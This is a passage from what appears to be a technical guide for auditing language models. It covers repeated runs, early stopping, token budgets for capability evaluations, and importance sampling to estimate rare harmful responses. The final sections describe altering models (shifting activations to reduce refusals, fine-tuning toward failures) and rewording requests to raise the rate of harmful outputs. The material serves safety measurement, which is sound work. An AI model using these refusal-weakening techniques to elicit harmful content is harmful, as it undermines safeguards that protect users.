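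With the variances that Zhou and colleagues measured, a second run per problem is worthwhile once a new problem uses about seven times as much of the budget as a run, and five runs are best at about 88 times. If an auditor chooses five runs and a new problem turns out to use ten times as much as assumed, or a tenth as much, the interval is at most 9% wider than with the best number of runs. An auditor needs a pilot with two or three runs per task because single runs can't separate the two variances.

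Repeats matter more when comparing two models on the same tasks, because the same tasks tend to be hard for both and much of the between-task variance cancels. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that run-to-run noise usually makes up most of the remaining variance. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, a difference between two models has to reach about 11 points to be statistically significant if the analysis ignores that they answered the same questions. Comparing the answers question by question lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. A run on a new question would still reduce uncertainty more than a repeat, but HumanEval has only 164 questions.

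Finally, an audit that measures consistency needs repeats, as in the τ-bench example. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports ten runs of coding agents on each of 500 software-repair tasks. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five. An auditor can estimate the last two figures by counting the possible sets of five runs in which at least one run succeeds, or all five do. If an agent solves a task in seven of ten runs, all five runs succeed in 21 of the 252 possible sets, or about 8%.

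A small improvement on a single run means little. In the same data, the best and worst of an agent's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, even though each score was an average over 500 tasks. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues found that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs per task, and a 1-point improvement about 36.

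### Using repeats to narrow a confidence interval

A few repeats can also show that an estimate is precise, even if they barely change it. An audit might plan five runs on each of 880 tasks and use the average over all 4,400 runs as the reference value. If each task's five runs all have the same outcome, one run per task gives that average exactly. An auditor who has seen only one run per task can't know this, because the results could look the same if the outcomes varied between runs. A valid confidence interval has to allow for both possibilities, so it stays wide.

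Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, use a fifth of the budget to measure how often two runs of the same task disagree. With 1,100 outputs, their design runs every task once, runs 220 randomly chosen tasks a second time, and counts the pairs that disagree. If few do, the runs the auditor skipped would mostly have matched the ones observed, which limits the possible error and narrows the interval. The auditor chooses all the runs before seeing any results, and the guarantee needs no assumptions about how the outcomes arise.

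They tested the design on recorded outputs from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, for 16 model configurations. They compared it with a simple random sample of 1,100 of the 4,400 outputs. At the same 95% confidence level, the design's intervals were narrower on average for 15 of the 16 configurations, and the median width fell by 30.6%.

Most of the improvement in the estimate itself came from covering every task. With 880 outputs and no repeats, the mean squared error was already 89% lower than with a random sample of the same size, but the interval was 56% wider. The auditor needed the repeats to show that the estimate was accurate.

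The method needs many tasks with consistent outcomes. In the median LiveCodeBench configuration, 89% of the tasks had the same outcome in all five runs. Cheng and colleagues calculated interval widths for perfectly consistent outcomes, with a tenth of the tasks repeated. The method's interval was 31% wider than random sampling's with 128 tasks and 34% narrower with 512. The method also did badly when one run could contain several attempts. It gave the narrower interval in only 6 of 144 comparisons with up to two agent attempts per run, and in 27 of 528 with up to 1,000 responses per run. An auditor shouldn't rely on it for a typical agent benchmark of 50 to 300 tasks.

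### Stopping early with optstop

All these designs fix the number of runs before the auditor knows how much the results will vary. AISI's tool optstop instead checks the results as they arrive and stops where more runs would add little.

optstop works at two levels. At the lower level, it estimates the model's success rate on each task and stops repeating a task once that estimate is precise enough. At the upper level, it combines results across a group of tasks, usually those for one model on one benchmark. For pass/fail scores, it models the log-odds of success on task i as μ + σz_i, where μ is the group's typical level, σ is the spread between tasks and z_i is a standard normal variable. Fitting this statistical model pulls the estimates for tasks with few runs towards the rest of the group. It also gives a credible interval for the group's average, which is a range that contains the average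 with a stated probability if the statistical model is right.

The precision rule ends a group's runs when this interval is narrower than a chosen width, such as 5 percentage points at 97% probability. The stabilisation rule is for groups whose interval narrows too slowly to reach that width. It fits a line to the most recent widths and ends the runs when the slope is close to zero, so a group may stop before it reaches the precision the auditor asked for.

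Stopping early is most dangerous when successes are rare, because a short string of failures can look conclusive. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, and makes the stabilisation rule five times stricter. *Knowing When to Stop*, the paper behind the tool, tests this safeguard on simulated data in which 0.65% of runs succeed. Without the safeguard, optstop stopped after 120 runs and estimated a rate of 2.7%. With it, optstop continued to 910 runs and estimated 0.8%. However, the simulation applied the safeguard to estimates below 10%, instead of the default 1%. At the default, an early estimate of 2.7% would probably not have triggered it, so an auditor looking for a rare dangerous capability should raise the threshold.

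The main test covered nine settings, combining three types of score with low, medium and high performance. The plan for each setting was ten runs on each of about 200 tasks. The tool let every run finish and recorded where it would have stopped.

| Type of score | Average share of runs saved | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 73% | 59% to 84% |
| Rubric grades from 0 to 10 | 75% | 57% to 92% |
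| Continuous | 95% | 93% to 97% |

The scores at the stopping points differed from the full-run scores by 0.6 points out of 100 on average and 2.2 at most. Continuous scores needed the fewest runs because each one carries more information than a pass-or-fail result. None of the nine settings tested the safeguard, because even the weakest model succeeded about 5% of the time.

The savings of 57% to 97% depend heavily on how many runs were planned. Ten runs per task is a lot for estimating an average. In five of the nine settings, optstop needed more than one full pass through the tasks, so an auditor who had planned one run per task would have finished sooner, though with a less precise result. AISI acknowledges that plans with fewer runs may save less. In the paper, with five runs planned on each of 100 tasks and the same target precision, the savings on three benchmarks were 46%, 52% and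 80%. In another test, optstop stopped at run 247 whether the plan was for 250 runs or 500, so the same work counted as a saving of 1% or 51%. The number of runs needed to reach a given precision is therefore more informative than the percentage saved.

The target interval width matters just as much. Across the three benchmarks with leaner plans, optstop used 608 of 1,500 runs to reach intervals 5 points wide, but only 117 to reach intervals 20 points wide.

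The intervals can also be too narrow. *Knowing When to Stop* reports a simulation in which 94% intervals contained the true average only about 80% of the time. This is probably mostly because the intervals omit between-task variance. They describe the average success rate on the tasks that optstop has run, but the simulation compared them with the average for the whole population of tasks. The between-task and within-task variance terms were equal in that simulation, so omitting the between-task term would by itself lower coverage to about 82%. The intervals are more trustworthy for the planned benchmark. In 90 replays of the pass/fail and continuous tests with the tasks in different orders, the interval always contained the full-run result.

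An auditor can check this on their own evaluations by running optstop on finished results, or alongside a full run, before letting it stop anything.

### Ranking models

If the aim is to rank several models, equal numbers of runs waste money on models whose position is already clear. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, start with a few evaluations of every model and then choose which model to evaluate next. They estimate the probability that models a and b are in the right order as

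$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{|\hat\mu_a-\hat\mu_b|}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2/n_a+\sigma_b^2/n_b}}\right),$$

where μ̂ is a model's average score so far, σ² is the variance of its scores, n is the number of evaluations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The next evaluation goes to the model for which it would raise these probabilities most, with more weight on pairs near the top. Close pairs and noisy models therefore get more of the budget.

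Suppose three models pass 70%, 68% and 50% of 100 runs each. The formula gives a 62% chance that the top two are in the right order and a 99.6% chance that the second and third are. More runs of the weakest model would help very little. If the top two models' scores stayed the same, another 100 runs of each would raise the chance that they are in the right order only from 62% to 67%, and reaching 95% would take a total of about 2,900 runs of each. At some point the auditor should report a tie. To find which models exceed a danger threshold, an auditor could use the same formula with the threshold in place of the other model's score.

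A simpler rule is to pick each model with probability proportional to 1 divided by its current rank. Zouhar and colleagues prove that this is the best allocation if all the models' scores are equally noisy and the importance of a position is proportional to 1 divided by the square of its rank. If every position matters equally instead, the same proof shows that each model should get the same number of runs. In simulations based on translation benchmarks, their adaptive methods ranked the top models more accurately than equal allocation did.

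Unequal allocation can make the comparison unfair if the strongest models get extra questions that are easier than the rest. Zouhar and colleagues correct for this by estimating each question's difficulty and predicting the missing scores. When evaluations differ in cost, *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* offers a rule for weighing each one's value against its cost and deciding when to stop.

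### Averaging a noisy judge

A judge model may also give the same response a different score each time. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) divides a fixed number of judge queries among responses to minimise the largest error in any response's average score. Each new query goes to the response with the highest σ_i²/n_i, where σ_i² is the variance of its scores and n_i is the number of queries it has received so far. Each response's number of queries ends up proportional to its variance. Neyman's rule, which minimises the error of the overall average, makes it proportional to the standard deviation instead.

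For example, if one response's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and another's have 1, the rule divides 26 queries into 1 and 25, and both averages have a standard error of 0.2. Equal division would give the noisier response's average a standard error of 0.28. Since the variances are unknown, the method begins with a pilot that queries every response equally, then uses a cautious upper estimate of each variance. On HelpSteer2, a collection of rated chatbot responses, the method needed about half as many queries as the closest practical alternative to reach the same worst-case error.

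This kind of averaging is useful when the audit relies on individual scores. It reduces the judge's randomness but not its bias, and it does little for a benchmark average if the judge is already consistent. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) found that re-running a panel of three judges contributed at most 0.18 percentage points of variation for each of three models, while sampling new responses contributed 0.25 to 0.45. These figures are rough because they come from only three sets of responses per model, but the paper spent its evaluation budget on new responses instead of more judging.

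## Short runs as a stand-in for long runs

An auditor also has to decide how long each run may last. A run with a small token budget is an approximate check on what the model would do with a large one, and its error has a known direction. If run i first succeeds after κ_i tokens, a cap of t tokens records that success only when κ_i ≤ t. Over N runs, the measured success rate is

$$S(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i\le t),$$

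where κ_i is infinite for a run that would never succeed. Raising t can add successes to the sum but can't remove any. Apart from sampling error, a capped score is therefore a lower bound on the score with a larger budget, and the bound is loose if the curve is still rising at the cap. An auditor who has made long runs can also read off the score at every smaller cap, as *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) does for security agents.

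The bound holds only if the audit counts a success at any point in the run. If only the final answer counts, a model that finds the right answer and then abandons it fails. The bound can also fail when runs with different budgets are separate. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents with little information about a redshift-estimation task did worse with a long budget than with a short one, probably because they pursued a wrong approach further. Agents that knew more about the task did better with the longer budget.

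### What larger budgets revealed

AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of larger budgets by testing six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks, with five runs per task in each of two conditions. The models were told whether each answer was correct in one condition, and only that it had been saved in the other. In both, they could keep submitting answers, and the software summarised earlier work when the context grew too long.

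The table compares scores at budgets typical of published evaluations with scores at the study's larger caps. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget, because some caps rose far more than others.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger cap | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
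| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's gain was small mostly because its budget increased only slightly. All six models were still improving when they reached the cap. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the study used only 12 of the benchmark's problems.

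The study also drew on earlier runs of AISI's cybersecurity tests, including 71 short hacking challenges capped at 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of these challenges only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more.

Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the frontier models' estimated time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The time horizon here is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes 80% of the time. The direction of the change is more reliable than the 14-hour figure, because AISI gives the length of the longest task in the suite as 12 hours, so the estimate extends a fitted curve beyond the tasks that the models attempted.

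Newer models gained more from the larger budget, so the cap also affected how fast progress appeared to be. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third.

On HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within the typical budget. But few runs came near the 10-million-token cap, because the software ended a run when the model gave three equivalent answers in a row. That happened in at least 99.5% of HealthBench runs. The plateau shows that these models gained little from continuing a single run under this set-up. Splitting the same total budget into ten shorter runs instead of one long run raised the share of conversations with at least one answer above a middling score from 50% to 78%.

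### Why repeats don't recover long successes

Repeating capped runs reduces the variance but not this bias, and even counting a task as solved if any repeat succeeds may not help. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that the number of tokens a model needs for a given task varies within a fairly narrow range on a log scale. A run that stops well short of that range will almost never succeed by luck.

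Suppose a task takes 10 million tokens in the median run, and about two-thirds of runs need between 6.3 and 16 million. If the variation is normal on a log scale, a run capped at 2 million succeeds about once in 4,000 attempts. Ten such runs use 20 million tokens and have about a 0.2% chance of producing any success, while one run capped at 20 million has a 93% chance of succeeding.

The same contrast appears on real benchmarks, but it is milder. On SWE-Bench Pro, McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget across ten runs beat one long run only when the total reached 23 to 30 million tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, where questions don't require a long sequence of actions, ten runs did better once the total reached about 219,000 tokens.

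A cap cuts off the longest tasks first because they take the most work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this effect from the benefit of spending more compute on the same task. AISI compared the time skilled humans need for 289 cyber and software tasks with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each one. Token use rose roughly as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes humans twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

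*The Last Ones*, a simulated attack on a company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Even if a thousand runs capped at 10 million tokens had all failed, that would not have shown that the models lacked the ability to complete it.

### Continuing a random sample of failures

An auditor can measure what the cap hides by making a short run on every task, then continuing a random sample of the failures up to the large cap. The successes need no long run, since they would still count as successes. If s is the share of tasks solved in short runs and q is the share of continued failures that eventually succeed, the estimated long-run score is

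$$\hat\theta=s+(1-s)\,q.$$

This is the corrected estimator with exact checks only on the cases where the residual might not be zero.

The invented model solves 25% of tasks in short runs and 40% in long ones. The auditor gives it 400 tasks with a cap of 2 million tokens per run, and it solves 100. The auditor then continues 60 of the 300 failed runs to 50 million tokens, and 12 of them succeed. The estimated long-run success rate is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.20, or 40%.

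If the short runs use 0.66 billion tokens and the continuations use 2.42 billion, the mixed design uses 3.1 billion in total, compared with 12.8 billion for running all 400 tasks to the large cap. Its standard error is 3.5 points for the score on these 400 tasks, or 4.2 points for the score on tasks of this kind in general. Using the same 3.1 billion tokens for about 97 long runs would give a standard error of 5 points for the general score. Long runs alone would need about 4.3 billion tokens to reach 4.2 points, so the mixed design saves a little over a quarter of the tokens.

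For a claim about tasks in general, the best share of failures to continue is

$$f^*=\sqrt{\frac{c_s}{c_x}\cdot\frac{q}{s(1-s)(1-q)}},$$

where c_s is the average cost of a short run and c_x the average extra cost of continuing a failure. In the example these are 1.65 million and 40.4 million tokens, so f* is 23%, close to the 20% that the auditor used. The auditor needs a pilot to estimate q. If longer tasks are more likely to need the extra budget, dividing the failures into strata by human time can improve the estimate.

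*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) uses the same statistical idea to predict how many steps an agent will need. It treats a stopped run as right-censored, meaning the time to success is unknown but longer than the time observed. The method continues each run with a known probability and applies a form of the corrected estimator, using a model's predictions as the approximate check. An auditor could do the same, using a prediction of which failures were close to success.

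As with any validation sample, the auditor has to choose at random which failed runs to continue, because continuing only the promising ones would probably make q too high. Stopping runs early because they look hopeless causes a similar problem. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) therefore treats a run as censored if it reached a limit fixed in advance, but excludes runs that ended because the software couldn't read the agent's output.

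The auditor also has to save the state of each run and its environment in order to resume the failed runs later. Restarting those tasks from the beginning would give the model a second chance at tasks it had failed by bad luck, so the estimate of its success rate in a single long run would be too high. If the software can't resume a run, the auditor should choose tasks for fresh long runs at random from the whole set, including those the model has already solved.

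A model that is told its budget may behave differently from the start depending on the budget's size. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, recommends telling agents their budget and notes that nobody knows how large this effect is. An agent told to expect 2 million tokens and then given 48 million more might do worse than one told to expect 50 million. To avoid this, the auditor can tell the agent about the large budget in every run or make fresh long runs.

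### Extrapolating the curve

Long runs would be unnecessary if short ones could predict their results. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In the post's example, a model that solves 5% of tasks at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling.

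In the worked example, suppose the short runs show success rates of 15% at 500,000 tokens, 20% at 1 million and 25% at 2 million. A straight line through these points rises by 5 points per doubling. Each continued run stands for five failures, so each late success adds 1.25 points to the estimate. If 8 of the 12 late successes came by 10 million tokens, 3 more by 25 million and the last by 50 million, the two methods give these scores:

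| Token budget | Straight line from short runs | Estimate from continued runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 25% | 25% |
| 10 million | 36.6% | 35% |
| 25 million | 43.2% | 38.8% |
| 50 million | 48.2% | 40% |

The line overshoots by 8 points at the large cap. The auditor should fit the final curve to both the short and continued runs, using a shape that can level off, such as a logistic curve in log tokens. Short runs alone give little evidence of where the curve will level off if it hasn't begun to bend within them.

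*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tracked four agent systems on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The agents' solutions kept improving, but at large budgets they improved more slowly than a straight line in log tokens would predict. A line fitted to the early part of those curves would therefore overstate later performance. Extrapolation can overestimate or underestimate a long run's score, whereas the raw score from a capped run is at least a lower bound on it.

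The opposite error occurs when a larger budget lets a model solve a new group of tasks. The smooth curve for a benchmark is an average of much steeper curves for individual tasks. If most of the remaining tasks need similar amounts of compute, the average can rise suddenly. If a model solves nothing under the short cap, there is no slope to extrapolate. Scoring partial progress can help, as AISI does by counting how many of the 32 steps in *The Last Ones* a model completes.

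Curves from older models aren't a safe substitute for measuring a new one. *EdgeBench* (2026) found that the amount agents improved their results over two hours grew about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.5, released seven months apart. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that some recent models keep improving beyond the largest amount of compute they used on any task in training, which makes dangerous capabilities harder to evaluate. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that performance eventually plateaus for models from every release period it examined. Both can be true if newer models plateau at larger budgets, in which case an auditor can't assume that last year's cap is still high enough.

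So far, short runs work better for comparing models than for forecasting their scores. Jorgensen and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 20 runs, each capped at 1 million tokens, and could distinguish successive generations of AI models. The full evaluation made five runs on each of 107 tasks, with each run capped at 50 million tokens, so it could use more than 1,300 times as many tokens in total. However, the tasks that a new model solved for the first time were hard to predict, and those tasks matter most in an audit for new dangerous capabilities. AISI lists forecasting high-budget performance from lower-budget runs as an open question and is developing methods for it.

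### Minimum informative budgets

A minimum informative budget is one large enough that a low score reflects the model rather than the cap. AISI is working to define such budgets by checking whether the range of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing. McFadyen and colleagues used a simple rule for describing a plateau, based on the slope over the last doubling before the cap:

$$g=\frac{S(\text{cap})-S(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10}2}.$$

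Growth counted as weak if the success rate rose by less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. That allows a gain of only 0.3 points over the last doubling, which is too small to measure in most audits. With 60 runs, as in each FrontierMath condition, a single success during the last doubling adds 1.7 points and puts growth well above the threshold. With no successes during that doubling, the 95% upper bound on the gain is still about 4.9 points, or 16 points per tenfold increase, even if every run is independent.

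An auditor who claims a plateau should therefore also report an interval for the remaining gain, estimated from the random sample of failed runs that were continued. If none of the 60 continued runs in the example had succeeded, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that raising the cap from 2 million to 50 million tokens would add less than 4 points.

Comparing two nearby budgets is a weaker test of whether short runs can stand in for long ones. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint testing exercise, found that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens hardly improved one model's results on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. If doubling the limit truly raised the success rate by 5.4 percentage points, there would still be an 11% chance that 40 independent runs would show no successes beyond the lower limit. A much larger increase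 on fewer tasks may reveal more, and it can be affordable, since AISI's cyber runs with a 50-million-token cap cost about $10 each on average.

The security company Irregular suggests tracking cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. AISI recommends finding the budget that minimizes this figure. That budget is useful for estimating what an attacker would pay, but it can be far too low for measuring what a model can do. In the worked example, each success takes about 3 million tokens at a cap of 500,000 and 80 million at a cap of 50 million. Choosing the lower cap would give a score of 15% for a model that can solve 40% of the tasks.

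For many published scores, readers can't check whether the cap was high enough. Of 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues examined, 42 gave no token budget. If auditors publish the whole curve, along with the cap and the rules for submitting answers, readers can see which part of the score a larger budget might change.

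## Estimating rare failures with importance sampling

A small sample can miss rare failures, just as a token cap can miss successes that need long runs. If a model gives a harmful response to a prompt once in 10,000 attempts, 500 samples contain no harmful response about 95% of the time (0.9999⁵⁰⁰ = 0.951), and the auditor estimates the rate at zero. Otherwise, the sample usually contains one harmful response, and the auditor overestimates the rate twentyfold.

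For a true rate θ and n plain samples, the relative error (the standard error divided by θ) is about 1/√(nθ). At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a relative error of 9% requires about 1.25 million samples. Importance sampling can reach the same precision with far fewer. The auditor draws responses from an altered model that fails more often, called the proposal, and then corrects the estimate for the alteration.

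### The estimator and its ideal proposal

Let p(x) be the probability that the target model gives response x to the prompt, and q(x) the probability that the proposal does. Let h(x) be 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The auditor draws n responses from the proposal and computes

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

The ratio p/q is the response's weight. If the proposal gives a response 100 times as often as the target does, each appearance counts as a hundredth. The average value of one term in the sum is

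$$\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)=\sum_x p(x)\,h(x)=\theta,$$

so the estimate is unbiased. The cancellation works only if the proposal has some chance of giving every harmful response that the target could give.

The ideal proposal produces only harmful responses, with the same relative frequencies as the target, so q(x) = p(x)h(x)/θ. Every weight then equals θ, and a single sample gives θ exactly. Nobody can build this proposal without knowing θ, but it shows that a good proposal should fail often and in the same ways as the target.

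Suppose a proposal fails 20% of the time and makes every harmful response 2,000 times as likely, so each failure has a weight of 1/2,000. About 100 of 500 samples are failures, and the estimate is (100 × 1/2,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000. The only uncertainty is in the number of failures, which gives a relative error of √(0.8/100), or 9%. Plain sampling would need 2,500 times as many samples for the same relative error.

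### Why unequal weights shrink the saving

No real proposal makes every failure more likely by the same factor. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)}{\theta^2}=\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\right].$$

Here r is the proposal's failure rate, and χ² is the variance of the weights among failures divided by the square of their mean. The first part shrinks as r increases. The second is zero if those weights are equal, but it can easily exceed the first.

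Suppose the target has two equally common types of failure, and the proposal produces the first type in 19.9% of samples and the second in 0.1%. The proposal still fails on 20% of samples, but each failure of the second type has 199 times the weight of one of the first. The relative error from 500 samples rises from 9% to 71%, and plain sampling would need only 40 times as many samples to match it, down from 2,500 times.

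Long responses make this worse because a response's weight is the product of its tokens' probability ratios. If the target gives each token of a 200-token response a probability 2% higher than the proposal does, the weight is 1.02²⁰⁰, or about 52.

### Building a proposal from the target model

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make the proposal by shifting the target model's activations so that it refuses less often. A larger shift produces more harmful responses but also makes the weights more uneven, because the proposal is further from the target. To limit this unevenness, they can blend the altered model's probabilities with the target's at each token, so that the proposal can give any response that the target can. They can also have the altered model write only the opening tokens and the target write the rest, so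 that the later tokens have the same probability under both and cancel out of the weight.

Blending the two models token by token gives only weak protection against large weights. With an equal blend, the ratio at each token can't exceed 2, but the product over 100 tokens could in principle reach 2¹⁰⁰. If the auditor instead draws half of the complete responses from the target model and half from the altered model, and computes every weight against this mixture, no weight exceeds 2. The variance is then at most about twice that of plain sampling, however bad the altered model is.

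To choose the size of the shift, the blend and the switching point, Angell and colleagues draw responses under random settings. They weight the harmful responses to match how often the target would produce them, then pick the setting that makes those weighted responses most probable. Testing another setting takes one pass over the existing responses, with no new sampling. They did this on 10% of the prompts and used the chosen setting for all of them.

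The main test used 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with no jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The exact check used 10,000 plain samples per request. Estimates from 500 to 1,000 weighted samples generally agreed with the exact check. The paper's figure of 10 to 20 times fewer samples comes from this comparison and excludes the compute for building and selecting the proposal.

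The agreement is weak evidence for the rarest failures, because at a rate of 1 in 10,000 the exact check finds one failure on average, which gives it a relative error of 100%. The comparison also left out requests for which the exact check found no failures. Importance sampling had a larger advantage for estimating sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) than hallucination, which was more common.

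The 10,000 samples also showed how much an auditor can miss by checking only one response. The table compares these samples with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token.

| Model | Requests with a harmful response, greedy decoding | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
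| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Judge errors could inflate the last column, because one mistake in 10,000 responses is enough to count a request. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one response for 63% of requests. This judge probably makes fewer mistakes than that. If it makes them equally often for every model, they can account for at most 17.9% of requests, which is Olmo-3-7B's figure, so most of Llama-3.1-8B's 74.0% comes from responses that are actually harmful.

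### Results from other methods

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) reran this method on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. For three kinds of harmful request, with failure rates of 3.8%, 2.6% and 0.25%, the average of five runs was off by 44%, 31% and 129%. Averaging five plain samples of the same size would typically have given errors of about 7%, 9% and 28%. For the first two kinds of request, the proposal failed less often than the target itself. Liu and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may not have found the best settings for this one, but an auditor should still try plain sampling first when failures aren't very rare.

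The paper's own method, weighted ensemble sampling, draws every token from the target model. It generates many responses in parallel and pauses them at checkpoints, where it groups the partial responses by how likely they seem to end in failure. It copies responses in small groups that seem likely to fail and drops some from crowded groups, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The estimate is unbiased regardless of how the groups are formed.

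The best version grouped responses first by the model's activations and later by the harm score. On a small story-writing model with a failure rate of about 1 in 80,000, it was 2.2 times as efficient as plain sampling. On the three kinds of request to Llama, its errors were 16%, 14% and 26%, not clearly better than plain sampling should achieve.

Yang and colleagues report much larger savings on much rarer events. They fine-tune a copy of the target model towards a signal that tends to accompany the failure, with a penalty for uneven weights. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the compute for training. Savings can grow this large because the compute needed for plain sampling rises in proportion to 1/θ.

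These events depended on whether particular tokens appeared, so the researchers could calculate reliable reference values, but the events are simpler than most harmful behaviour. The estimates were also rough. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates typically fell within a factor of 16 of the true probability.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need an altered model. It cuts a response at a random point, has the target model write a new ending, and decides whether to keep the new version by a rule that favours rare behaviour. It repeats this many times, varying the strength of that preference, then combines the results and reweights them to match the target model. The paper uses the method to estimate how often a model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. The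 method estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling could with about the same number of tokens, 400 million.

Doubling the length of the sampling chains changed some of the estimates for the rarest failures by almost their own size, so those estimates are reliable only to about an order of magnitude. The method also needs a score that rises gradually towards the failure. When Yang and colleagues tried it on events with known probabilities below about 1 in 100,000, it produced no instances, probably because small rewrites rarely reach an isolated kind of failure.

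### When the prompt is rare

All these methods estimate how often a model fails on one fixed prompt, where the randomness comes from sampling the model's output. A failure can also be rare because few prompts trigger it, even if the model fails every time on those prompts. Estimating this second kind of rarity requires sampling many different prompts, because running one prompt 10,000 times gives almost no information about the others.

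Angell and colleagues made 25 harmless paraphrases of each request and found that wording can greatly change the failure rate. For one request to Phi-4, paraphrasing raised the estimated rate from about 1 in a million to 19%. On a subset of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response within 100 samples for 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the worst paraphrases. An audit's estimate for one wording, even if very precise, can therefore be far off for other wordings of the same request.

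Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set up the first benchmark for rare prompts in language models. They drew random prompts from eight fixed distributions and measured how often a model's top choice for the next token was a particular target token. The models had only one, two or four layers, so the researchers could run 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random prompts per distribution to get reference values. They tested each method on 256 target tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, too few for plain sampling to find most of these target tokens even once.

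Two methods used importance sampling over prompts, with gradients showing which words made the target token more likely. Another method split the model's final activations into two parts and recombined parts from different prompts as if they were independent, which turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This can work even if nobody can find a prompt that triggers the failure, but the estimate is biased if the two parts are not actually independent.

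For an estimate θ̂ of a true probability θ, their score was

$$\frac{\theta}{\hat\theta}-\ln\frac{\theta}{\hat\theta}-1.$$

Lower scores are better, and a tenfold underestimate scores 6.7 while a tenfold overestimate scores 1.4. The importance-sampling methods scored best, followed by recombination. But an estimate of zero gets an infinite score, and the importance-sampling methods often gave zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates using a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

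Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reused the benchmark with a loss that stays finite at zero and needs no such adjustment. They also introduced a multilevel method, which breaks one tiny probability into a product of larger ones:

$$\Pr(s\ge\tau)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\Pr(s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1}).$$

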